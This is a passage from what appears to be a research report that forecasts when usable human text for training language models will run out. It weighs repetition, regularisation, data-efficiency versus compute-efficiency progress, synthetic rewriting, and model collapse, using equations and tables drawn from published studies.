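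But small differences between the curves matter a lot at large scales. With an exponent of 0.235 and an E of 1.92, the standard recipe would reach a loss 0.08 above E on 100 trillion tokens, and the best combination of weight decay and ensembles would reach 0.06 above it. The recipes differ by less than 0.03, while the fitted values of E differ by up to 0.07, so the curves can't be used to tell which recipe would be better at that scale, let alone how much text it would save.

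Predictions from different laws also diverge as the dataset grows. For a model of unlimited size with strong weight decay, trained on 200 million tokens, SoftQ predicts a loss of 3.06 and the results of Kim and colleagues give 3.43. For 100 trillion tokens, SoftQ predicts 0.84 and their curve gives about 2.0. Both groups used text from DCLM.

Bryant and Liu's formula also raises doubts about ordinary repetition. The table uses the constants they fitted to the runs by Muennighoff and colleagues. It shows how many times as much fresh text a single pass would need to match unlimited passes over a given dataset, if the developer can choose any model size in both cases.

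| Distinct tokens | Gain from unlimited passes |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.5 |
| 10 billion | 1.9 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 |

The gain shrinks because undertraining falls rapidly as the dataset grows, with an exponent of 0.93. One pass over a large enough dataset removes nearly all of it, so repetition would add almost nothing at 100 trillion tokens. This prediction is also fragile, because the predicted benefit of repetition at 100 billion tokens is a drop in loss of about 0.02, while an error of 4.6% on runs with a lot of text amounts to about 0.11. The result is a reason to extend the range for the value of repetition downward, but it is too uncertain to replace the baseline's threefold credit.

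### How far a larger model can go

Once text runs out, a developer can also keep the dataset fixed and enlarge the model, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They estimate that this can provide the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, the same gain as having up to ten times as much text.

Their calculation relied on the Chinchilla formula, which has no overfitting term. The formula by Bryant and Liu gives a best size for each amount of distinct text, even with unlimited passes:

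N* = (αa × U^δ / (γc))^(1/(α+γ))

Below the best size, the model has too little capacity, and above it, the extra overfitting outweighs the extra capacity. With the constants from Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, the best size for 200 million tokens is about 220 million parameters. Kim and colleagues found a somewhat higher best size with the standard recipe, since their model with 600 million parameters still did better than the one with 1.4 billion.

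For 100 trillion tokens, the same constants give a best size of 2.8 trillion parameters. That is smaller than the 5 trillion that would be compute-optimal for a single pass, so there would be no room for undertraining. This extrapolation is as fragile as the one for repetition, and its exponents have wide margins of error, with γ, for example, ranging from 0.6 to 1.7.

Strong weight decay removes the turning point, at least up to 140 times the compute-optimal size, the largest that Kim and colleagues tested. But the gains from adding parameters still approach a limit. In their fitted curve, the loss above the asymptote falls almost in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of parameters, compared with roughly 1/N^0.35 in the Chinchilla formula. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters captured about 90% of the improvement that the curve allows beyond 150 million, so further scaling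 could lower the loss by only another 0.04.

Two orders of magnitude is therefore best treated as an upper estimate that depends on good regularisation. Undertraining doesn't change the exhaustion date, because it doesn't change the size of the stock or the training set, but it does affect how soon afterwards progress slows. Villalobos and colleagues calculated three to six further years of progress, a period that would be shorter if large models overfit.

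### The multiplier to use in a forecast

The baseline of 300 trillion tokens already includes adjustments for quality filtering and repetition, so multiplying it by the gains in the 2023 repetition law would count repetition twice. The gains that Kim and colleagues measured can be applied without double counting, but they require far more compute than developers will have when the text runs out.

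A compute-optimal model trained for one pass over 100 trillion distinct tokens has 5 trillion parameters and takes 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. On the central path, a developer has about one and a half times that much compute for pretraining in May 2029, the exhaustion date. The single model whose gain was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much text was 140 times the compute-optimal size and made 8 passes, so it took about 1,100 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass. The ensemble of five took about 11,000 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass, assuming each member made the 16 passes prescribed by the researchers' tuning rule.

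The table applies these proportions to 100 trillion tokens. The last column assumes that compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and that half of it goes to pretraining.

| Method | Gain beyond repetition | Compute (FLOP) | Date affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes | none, already counted | 4.5 × 10^27 | 2029 |
| Strong weight decay, at break-even | 1 | 4 to 5 × 10^29 | early 2033 |
| Strong weight decay, very large model | 2.1 | 3 × 10^30 | late 2034 |
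| Ensemble of five very large models | 3.75 | 3 × 10^31 | late 2036 |

All the language-model experiments described here used dense models. If overfitting depends on total parameters, a mixture-of-experts model would start to overfit at a lower compute budget, and strong regularisation would become useful earlier than the dates given above.

For an exhaustion date before 2033, the extra multiplier should be 1. A generous alternative is 1.3, the estimated value of training on text with random gaps. That multiplier would delay the central date by about five months. Better selection of training text would add less. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which it helped about as much as 20% more data, which would delay the date by less than four months. For dates from late 2034 onwards, a multiplier of 2 is defensible if the small-scale results hold.

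The value of ordinary repetition matters more for the central forecast. A reasonable range is 1.5 to 5, with 3 as the central value. The low end allows for the possibility that repetition is worth less on very large datasets, and the high end is the limit that Villalobos and colleagues chose. On the central path, the text would run out in March 2028 with a value of 1.5 and in March 2030 with a value of 5.

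## Separating progress that saves data from progress that saves compute

Researchers usually measure improvement in training methods as compute efficiency, meaning how little training compute a method needs to reach a given loss or capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, puts the gain at roughly two- to sixfold a year. Subtracting this rate from the growth in demand for data can mislead, because a method can need less compute without needing less data. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient, the subtraction would imply that the text never runs out.

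Progress that saves compute can increase the demand for data, as the Chinchilla law did. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, calculated that switching from Kaplan's 2020 advice to the Chinchilla split cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four. The switch saved compute by training smaller models on more text.

### Two multipliers in the Chinchilla formula

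A forecast needs separate terms for the two kinds of progress:

L = E + A/(eN × N)^α + B/(eD × D)^β

Here eN is parameter efficiency and eD is data efficiency. Both equal 1 for the method used in a chosen reference year. If eD later reaches 2, a developer gets as much from 10 trillion tokens as from 20 trillion with the old method. Ho and colleagues used the same structure for their 2024 estimate, with both multipliers growing exponentially.

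The products eN × N and eD × D are the effective parameters and effective tokens. Since training compute C is 6ND, multiplying effective parameters by effective tokens gives eN × eD × C/6, so compute efficiency is eN × eD. A threefold gain in compute efficiency could come entirely from better use of data, entirely from better use of parameters, or from both, and we can't tell which from the compute figure alone.

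Suppose a developer spends its whole compute budget on the best model it can train. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of effective tokens to effective parameters stays at 20, so

eD × D = √(20 × eN × eD × C/6)

Dividing both sides by eD gives

D = √(20 × (C/6) × eN/eD)

Demand for text scales as √(C × eN/eD). Data-saving progress lowers it only by the square root, because the saving also makes compute go further, and the developer spends part of the gain on a better model that needs more effective tokens. Parameter-saving progress raises demand, since it frees compute for processing more text. If eN and eD grow at the same rate, demand does not change at all. (In the repaired Chinchilla formula, α and β differ slightly. The power on eD becomes 0.51 and the power on eN 0.49, which makes little difference.)

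The same algebra gives an optimal ratio of 20 × eN/eD tokens per actual parameter. Nesov's guesses of 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter for mixture-of-experts models imply that eN is three to six times eD. The central demand path already uses 120, so adding this gain again would count it twice.

The result is different for a developer who only wants to match an existing model. Matching it takes a fixed number of effective tokens, so the need for text falls by the full eD, and eN has no effect. But the exhaustion date depends on the largest training sets, which belong to developers trying to build better models than any that exist.

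### What the difference does to the date

The baseline is a stock of 300 trillion tokens, a training set of 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and demand that grows 2.4-fold a year. In this scenario, eD grows 1.5-fold a year while eN stays constant.

| Credit for data saving | Growth of demand | Years to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4-fold | 3.4 |
| Square root | 2.4/√1.5 = 1.96-fold | 4.5 |
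| Full | 2.4/1.5 = 1.6-fold | 6.4 |

The square-root rule moves the forecast exhaustion date from September 2027 to autumn 2028. Counting all algorithmic progress as data savings would move it to late summer 2030, which is almost two years too late for a developer at the frontier.

The split between the two kinds of progress matters even more. The next table shows scenarios in which compute efficiency triples every year and only the source of that gain changes.

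| Source of the threefold gain | Years to exhaustion, compute all spent | Years to exhaustion, only matching a fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| All data efficiency | 9.2 | never |
| Half each | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| All parameter efficiency | 2.1 | 3.4 |

In the last column, the baseline growth of 2.4-fold is the rate at which the target itself rises. The "never" in the top row comes from the simple subtraction and holds only if all progress saves data and developers never use the savings to train better models.

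Demand for data at the frontier would stop growing only if eD/eN rose as fast as compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put compute growth at fivefold a year.

Forecasters also risk counting past progress twice. The historical rate of 2.4-fold comes from years in which methods were already improving, so it includes the effect of any data those improvements saved or consumed. A forecaster who extrapolates this rate should adjust it only for a change in the rate of progress. A projection from compute with a fixed number of tokens per parameter doesn't include such progress, so the forecaster should add the whole future change in eD/eN.

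Data efficiency stays useful after the text has run out. If eD grew 1.5-fold a year while the stock of text stayed fixed, the data penalty would still fall by about 14% a year.

### Estimates based on loss

In 2024 Ho and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using each model's size, training data, publication date and loss on one of three standard test collections. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold gain each year.

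Their preferred version has separate rates for data and parameters. The central estimates imply that eD grew about 2.5-fold a year and eN only 1.06-fold. Taken at face value, these rates would slow the growth of demand from 2.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year and delay exhaustion by about three years. But neither rate is statistically significant. A higher estimate for one meant a lower estimate for the other, so only the combined rate was stable. Anson Ho later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the gain to parameters instead. Swapping the two rates would make demand grow 3.7-fold a year.

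The combined rate assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind the total. They removed modern components from a small transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, an older type of network, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would predict a factor of 21.7.

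The efficiency advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023 gives 352-fold. The switch to Chinchilla scaling multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and all the scale-independent changes together multiplied it by only 2.6. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes contribute 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is sensitive to the fitted curves, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold.

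If most gains depend on scale, the yearly rate depends on the point of comparison. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The transformer is the right comparison for a data forecast because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to transformers, so its exponents already include their advantage over LSTMs. Only the factor of 2.6 is left to add, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts that to a log rate of 0.09 a year, or about 9%. This figure excludes gains from better data because Gundlach and colleagues did not test them.

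The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a higher rate. Contributors try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as fast as possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that compute efficiency on this task rose 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, with the dataset unchanged. Some of the records rely on tricks that their inventors don't expect to work on larger models.

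### Estimates based on benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, then fitted

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much additional compute helps when the method stays the same. Models of the same generation share a training recipe, so k can be estimated by comparing them. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, it averaged 0.168. The remainder, b, represents the quality of the methods and data. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

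Almost all the uncertainty is in k. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range is 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Because b combines everything except compute, it cannot be split into eN and eD.

Some estimates are much higher. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher (2025) measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and one version of the analysis gave an average of 44-fold a year. Such comparisons often use only a few models and can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. The comparisons also describe developers who are catching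 up and can train on a stronger model's outputs, so they are weak evidence of how much text the strongest model needs.

Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI newsletter, February 2026) and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". His own best guess was a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, including progress in post-training.

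### Crossing old models with new data

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), an experiment published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, is the most direct comparison of data and model improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a representative open training recipe and a representative public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. Patel and Han then trained models with combinations of recipe and dataset, on budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and chose the best model size for each combination and budget. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets are not comparable.

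At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the newer model recipe was worth a 3.7-fold increase. These gains average 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for the recipe. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain.

Using the 2025 recipe and the 2025 data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold improvement that multiplying the separate gains (12.0 and 3.7) would give. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern when they combined model components, so forecasters who multiply separate estimates will probably overstate the total.

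| Estimate | Measure | Yearly gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, relative to LSTMs | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold |
| Gundlach | Speedrun, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han | Benchmarks, better models only | 1.24-fold |
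| Patel and Han | Benchmarks, better data only | 1.51-fold |
| Patel and Han | Benchmarks, both together | 1.57-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks, frontier models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |

None of these is a rate of data efficiency. Even the "better data" row gives the compute that better data saves.

### The dispute over data's share

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on this data. Anson Ho largely agrees that data matters more than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and he doubts that the differences between their architectures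 could explain that. But he isn't sure that better data explains the rest, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs still found very fast progress.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives learning algorithms an even smaller role. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, they have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he considers nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The 600-fold saving could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. The last three numbers are guesses chosen to fit the total, so the breakdown shows only that his account is possible.

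Gundlach disagrees with the claim that most progress is data progress. The largest GPT-2 model processed about 100 billion tokens, and a 2024 replication matched its score on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. Gundlach credits much of this three- to fourfold gain to the replication's better balance between model size and data and its use of fresh text, whereas GPT-2 probably went through a small dataset about ten times. Gundlach estimates that improving the text without adding more of it was worth only a factor of two to four over the period.

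Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Educational pages can raise a model's score on school-style questions without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so benchmark studies attribute more progress to data than loss studies do. Gundlach accepts this and is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised benchmarks. Model size also matters, according to Patel and Han, because careful filtering helps small models like theirs most. Small models have little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality.

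### Better data is not the same as needing less data

The GPT-2 replication also shows how a gain in data quality can increase the use of human text. GPT-2 made ten passes over about 10 billion distinct tokens, processing about 100 billion in total. The replication processed less than a third of that total, but if its tokens were all distinct, it used up to three times as much human text as GPT-2.

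Filtering has a similar effect. Suppose a filter keeps a share q of the available text, and each token it keeps is worth v average tokens. The compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of v, regardless of q. The effective stock changes by a factor of q × v, so it grows only if v is greater than 1/q.

DCLM-baseline is about 15% of the size of Essential-Web. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claim that DCLM's text is ten times as efficient as older datasets, but note that most older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another. If v were 10, choosing DCLM over Essential-Web would increase the effective stock by half. If v were 3, that choice would cut the stock by more than half while still saving two-thirds of the compute. This example is only illustrative, because the two collections differ in more than their filters. A developer can put the rejected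 pages back, but then loses some of the efficiency gain.

A forecast should therefore not treat the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han credit to data as a 12-fold rise in eD. Most of their datasets are selected from the same Common Crawl archive, and Patel and Han describe such curation as "consumption of a finite stock". The baseline also already accounts for filtering, because it counts only 10% to 40% of the data as usable. Experts can also write better data to order, and the forecast should count that text as new supply.

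### Nobody has measured the trend in data efficiency

No published study appears to have measured how fast eD is growing. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues comes closest in form, but it is not statistically significant and cannot separate gains due to better text from gains due to using the same text better.

The speedrun comes closest in substance, because the text and the model size stay nearly constant. The 2024 starting point needed 10 billion tokens to reach the target loss. According to the project page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, a later record needed 0.73 billion, nearly 14 times fewer. If the starting point is treated as a recipe from 2019, as Gundlach does, the reduction averages about 1.45-fold a year over the seven years to 2026.

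This is probably an upper limit for eD, because a model that uses its parameters better also reaches the target with fewer tokens. With the repaired Chinchilla constants, the whole reduction could be explained by eN and eD each rising only 3.8-fold, or 1.2-fold a year, which would not have changed demand for data at the frontier. The speedrun also rewards fast learning when text is plentiful. In Bryant and Liu's terms, it reduces undertraining, which a developer short of text could also reduce with more passes over the same text. It provides no evidence about overfitting.

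NanoGPT Slowrun tests the opposite situation, with little text and unlimited compute. In March 2026, Q Labs reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency after a few weeks. An ensemble totaling 18 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. Such a fast gain shows that little effort had gone into this problem before, so extrapolating it as a yearly rate would be wrong.

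Researchers can already compare the data efficiency of two training methods. Like Kim and colleagues, they calculate how much text a reference method would need to match each method's loss, then take the ratio of the two amounts as the gain in data efficiency. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) both use this procedure.

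To turn this into a trend, someone would have to apply it to the recipes of successive years. Patel and Han's set of recipes would be a good start, but the experiment would have to fix the number of distinct tokens instead of the compute. Every recipe would train on the same text, with its model size, number of passes and weight decay tuned separately, and researchers would measure its loss on the same unseen text. They would also have to repeat the experiment with larger datasets to find out whether the ratio between recipes stays the same.

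Until then, the forecast has to assume a growth rate for eD/eN. If the 1.24-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han found for models came entirely from parameter efficiency, the ratio would fall by about 20% a year. If the speedrun's savings were all data efficiency, the ratio would grow by almost 50% a year. The table applies this range to the central demand path, using the square-root rule from December 2026.

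| Yearly change in eD/eN | Exhaustion date on the central path |
|---|---|
| 0.8-fold | December 2028 |
| None | May 2029 |
| 1.2-fold | October 2029 |
| 1.5-fold | August 2030 |

The most defensible central estimate is no change to the date when data runs out, because the evidence does not establish which multiplier is growing faster. The range is wider toward later dates, since data-saving progress could delay that date by as much as fifteen months.

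## Counting synthetic data and practice on checkable tasks

Synthetic text is already plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, or almost half the usable human text on the indexed web. Forecasters need to estimate how much human text each of these tokens can replace, which depends on where the information in the synthetic text comes from.

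| Kind of synthetic data | Where new information enters | Available to the most advanced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten documents | The source text, presented in new ways | Yes |
| New text from a model's own knowledge | Nowhere, beyond what the model has already read | Yes |
| Text from a stronger model | The teacher, which had more data or compute | No |
| Attempts at tasks a program can check | The checker's verdict | Yes |

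In experiments that train a model on rewritten documents, the model that does the rewriting has usually read far more text than the one being trained. A gain credited to rewriting may therefore partly come from learning from a stronger model.

### Rewriting existing text

To rewrite a corpus, a developer gives a model one document at a time and prompts it to restate the content, for example as an encyclopedia article, a list of questions and answers or a maths problem. Rewriting adds no facts, but a model trained on several wordings of the same fact is less likely to memorise one particular sentence.

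Developers already rewrite training text on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Su and colleagues rewrote about 2 trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using rewritten text or benefiting from it.

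Both groups also ran controlled experiments, as did Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models. The table shows a main result from each group.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Rewritten share | Result |
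|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | up to 3 billion | up to 200 billion | 33% | Same loss as unfiltered web text, 5 to 10 times faster |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 180 billion | 40% | Same benchmark score as RedPajama, 7.7 times faster |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | 50% | Benchmark average of 15.3, against 13.8 for DCLM |
| Roberts and colleagues | 22 billion | 76 billion | 32% | Loss of 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 without rewrites |

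These speed-ups are not reliable exchange rates between synthetic and human tokens. In the *BeyondWeb* experiment, 13.9 billion human tokens and 9.3 billion synthetic ones did as well as 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. Crediting the whole difference to the synthetic tokens would make each worth almost 18 human ones. But RedPajama is a lightly filtered web collection, and the synthetic text was rewritten from a high-quality part of DCLM, so much of the gain may come from better source material. Kang and colleagues also used unfiltered web text as their baseline.

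A smaller test in *BeyondWeb* controls for quality by starting from the same good web text each time. The models have 1 billion parameters and are trained on 20 billion tokens each.

| Training text | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion distinct human tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion human tokens and 10 billion tokens of machine-written continuations | 46.2% |
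| 10 billion human tokens and a rewritten version of them | 49.2% |

On this measure, a rewritten token is worth more than a fresh human one, probably in part because of style. Only about 2.7% of web text is conversational, while benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so rewriting pages as questions and answers prepares a model for the benchmarks. Rewriting has less of this advantage when the measure is a model's loss on ordinary web text.

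In two studies, models trained best on a mix of rewritten and original text. Kang and colleagues found that rewritten text alone trained models no faster than web text alone, and that the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Roberts and colleagues found that the best share rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. At the larger budget, a model trained only on rewrites had a loss of 1.052, barely lower than that of a model trained on none.

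Roberts and colleagues averaged the loss over 16 kinds of text, and code alone accounts for a third of the total gain. On C4, a general web collection, the loss did not fall at all. The human training text, FineWeb-Edu, contains little code, but the rewriter was trained on a lot of it. Much of the gain therefore looks like knowledge passed on by the rewriter.

When Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM, a stronger collection, the best share fell to about 8%. By their fitted formula, the improvement was equal to about 10% more text. Frontier developers also start from carefully filtered text, so their gain is probably closer to this smaller one.

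### How the value falls with volume

An exchange rate converts synthetic tokens into human ones:

H = S × v

S is the number of synthetic tokens generated, v is their average value, and H is the number of distinct human tokens they can replace. The value falls as S grows, because the tenth rewrite of a page teaches less than the first. The curve from the 2023 repetition law has this property. With an adjustable starting value, it gives

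v = (g/r) × (1 − e^(−v₀r/g))

Here r is the number of synthetic tokens per distinct human token, and v₀ is the value of the first synthetic tokens. The ceiling g is the most that synthetic text can add, as a proportion of the human text. If g is 0.5, rewriting can make 100 trillion human tokens worth at most 150 trillion.

Qin and colleagues fixed v₀ at 1 and fitted this curve to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They found that the ceiling is lower for larger models and for models with more human text per parameter. The next table uses their constants for models with 20 human tokens per parameter.

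| Parameters | Ceiling for rewriting | Ceiling for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 94 million | 8 | 8 |
| 600 million | 0.7 | 4 |
| 7 billion | 0.03 | 1.5 |

Instead of rewriting human text, a developer can always repeat it. The baseline forecast already accounts for repetition, so only what rewriting adds beyond that counts as new supply. On these figures, it adds nothing for large models.

Roberts and colleagues object that their 22-billion-parameter model still benefited. But that run had plenty of fresh text, and much of its gain came from a rewriter with more knowledge of code. The result shows that the extrapolation can fail, but not that a developer who has run out of text would benefit as much.

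*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* directly measures how much synthetic data adds beyond repeating the human text. A 300-million-parameter model was trained on 200 million human tokens, with the number of passes and the weight decay already tuned. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote every document up to 32 times. The human documents averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708, so 32 rewrites supplied about 18 synthetic tokens for each human one. Adding them was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text, so a synthetic token was worth 0.48/18, or about 0.026 human tokens.

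The researchers then joined all the rewrites of a document into one long text, a "megadoc", which raised the gain to 1.64 times. Another method split each document into pieces and inserted machine-written reasoning connecting them. This was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much human text and used only about 11 synthetic tokens per human token, so each synthetic token was worth about 0.073 human tokens.

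The gain from plain rewriting had nearly levelled off at 32 rewrites, so 0.48 is a reasonable ceiling for that method. The first rewritten tokens were probably each worth well under one human token, because the loss kept falling up to that point. If they had each been worth a full human token, the gain would have levelled off after a handful of rewrites.

The ceiling can be much lower within a single subject. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) generated maths text from web documents and found that improvements levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Even if each of those tokens were as useful as a human-written one, they would add 0.3% to a stock of 100 trillion. They may be very useful for maths, but they hardly affect a forecast based on token counts.

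### Rewriting without a stronger teacher

Frontier developers have no stronger model to learn from, so the most relevant experiments use a rewriter that has seen only the same human text. Roberts and colleagues came close to this. For each model size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on 5 billion tokens, then taught it to follow instructions with 1,000 examples from a stronger model. They trained new models on mixtures of the original text and its rewrites, and fitted the law

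L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the Chinchilla penalties. R is the rewritten share of the training tokens, and T is the amount of distinct human text. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens, and it depends on the mix of human and rewritten text. F is a penalty for repeating the human text. It starts after the first pass and shrinks as R rises, because rewrites replace some of the repeats.

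At every model size, the best model trained on a mixture of human and rewritten text had a lower loss than the best model trained on human text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with compute equal to three passes over the human text to 71% with compute equal to 24 passes. But on question answering, training on human text alone remained better up to the equivalent of six passes.

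This is good evidence that training on rewritten text can work better than repeating the original, even without much help from a teacher model. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the models trained only on human text began to overfit after three passes, while Kim and colleagues, using strong weight decay, still benefited from 8 to 16 passes. A better-regularised baseline might therefore reduce the advantage, as it did for diffusion models.

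In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same corpus in another way. They found pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trained a model to write the second from the first. They used this model to generate new documents for training a 3-billion-parameter model. That model trained on up to 1 trillion tokens, with 50 billion distinct tokens of human text available. The method worked better than training on the human text 20 times, and it achieved a significant part of the gain from having 20 times as much human text. Ordinary training treats documents separately, so the new information was the relationship between them, which was already in the corpus.

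### New text from a model's knowledge

Textbook-style synthetic text does worse than rewritten text. Kang and colleagues had a model write textbook chapters on topics drawn from web pages. Models trained only on these chapters had notably higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture containing one-third textbooks did better. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it gave lower loss than plain web text after about 20 billion tokens of training.

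Such text may help partly because it is condensed. In *BeyondWeb*, training on textbooks and stories written by a large model gave a benchmark average of 47.1%, compared with 46.7% for simple summaries of web pages by a smaller model. The machine-written continuations in the earlier table matched fresh human text, but the model that wrote them was trained on far more than the 20 billion tokens in the test.

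A synthetic token from a stronger teacher model can be worth well over one human token. Yang and colleagues cite a case where such text was seven times as effective as human text, but say the gains soon level off as the student approaches its teacher's ability. Companies that are catching up can use stronger teachers to save much of the human text they would otherwise need, but a forecast for the largest training runs should leave out this saving.

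Beyond a certain size, larger rewriting models do not keep producing better text. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1 billion parameters, and *BeyondWeb* found little beyond 3 billion. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model did better than a 3-billion one and at least as well as a 70-billion one. These results suggest that rewriting is a fairly simple skill, and that most of the value of rewritten text comes from the source when the rewriter hasn't read about subjects the source lacks.

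### Model collapse

When models train on text written by earlier models, errors can build up over generations, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 documents, each containing a different fact, and that it only memorises them and writes by picking one at random. Its first 100 outputs become the entire training set for the next model, and so on. The chance that a given document is never picked in the first round is 0.99^100, or 37%, so about 63 facts remain. About 47 remain after the second round and 16 after the tenth. A lost fact can't return, and eventually every document contains the same one.

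Real models also generalise, but a similar loss occurs when each generation fits a smooth curve to its data. Suppose a model estimates the mean and variance of 100 numbers, then draws 100 new ones from the matching bell curve for the next model to fit. With the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round, leaving 37% of the original after 100 rounds. Rare values disappear first. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that this kind of collapse is unavoidable for bell curves when synthetic data completely replaces real data.

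Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse in 2023, and their results made synthetic data look dangerous. In early 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues argued that synthetic data could worsen scaling laws even after one generation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that models collapse when each round of synthetic data replaces the human data, and that adding to the human data instead prevents it. In the example, keeping the original 100 documents and adding 100 new ones each round means that no fact can disappear. The errors also stay bounded. Suppose a statement appears in a proportion p of all human documents. A sample of n documents estimates that proportion with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When the collection grows by n documents each round, the sampling error of batch t moves the overall proportion by only 1/t of its size. The total variance is therefore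 at most

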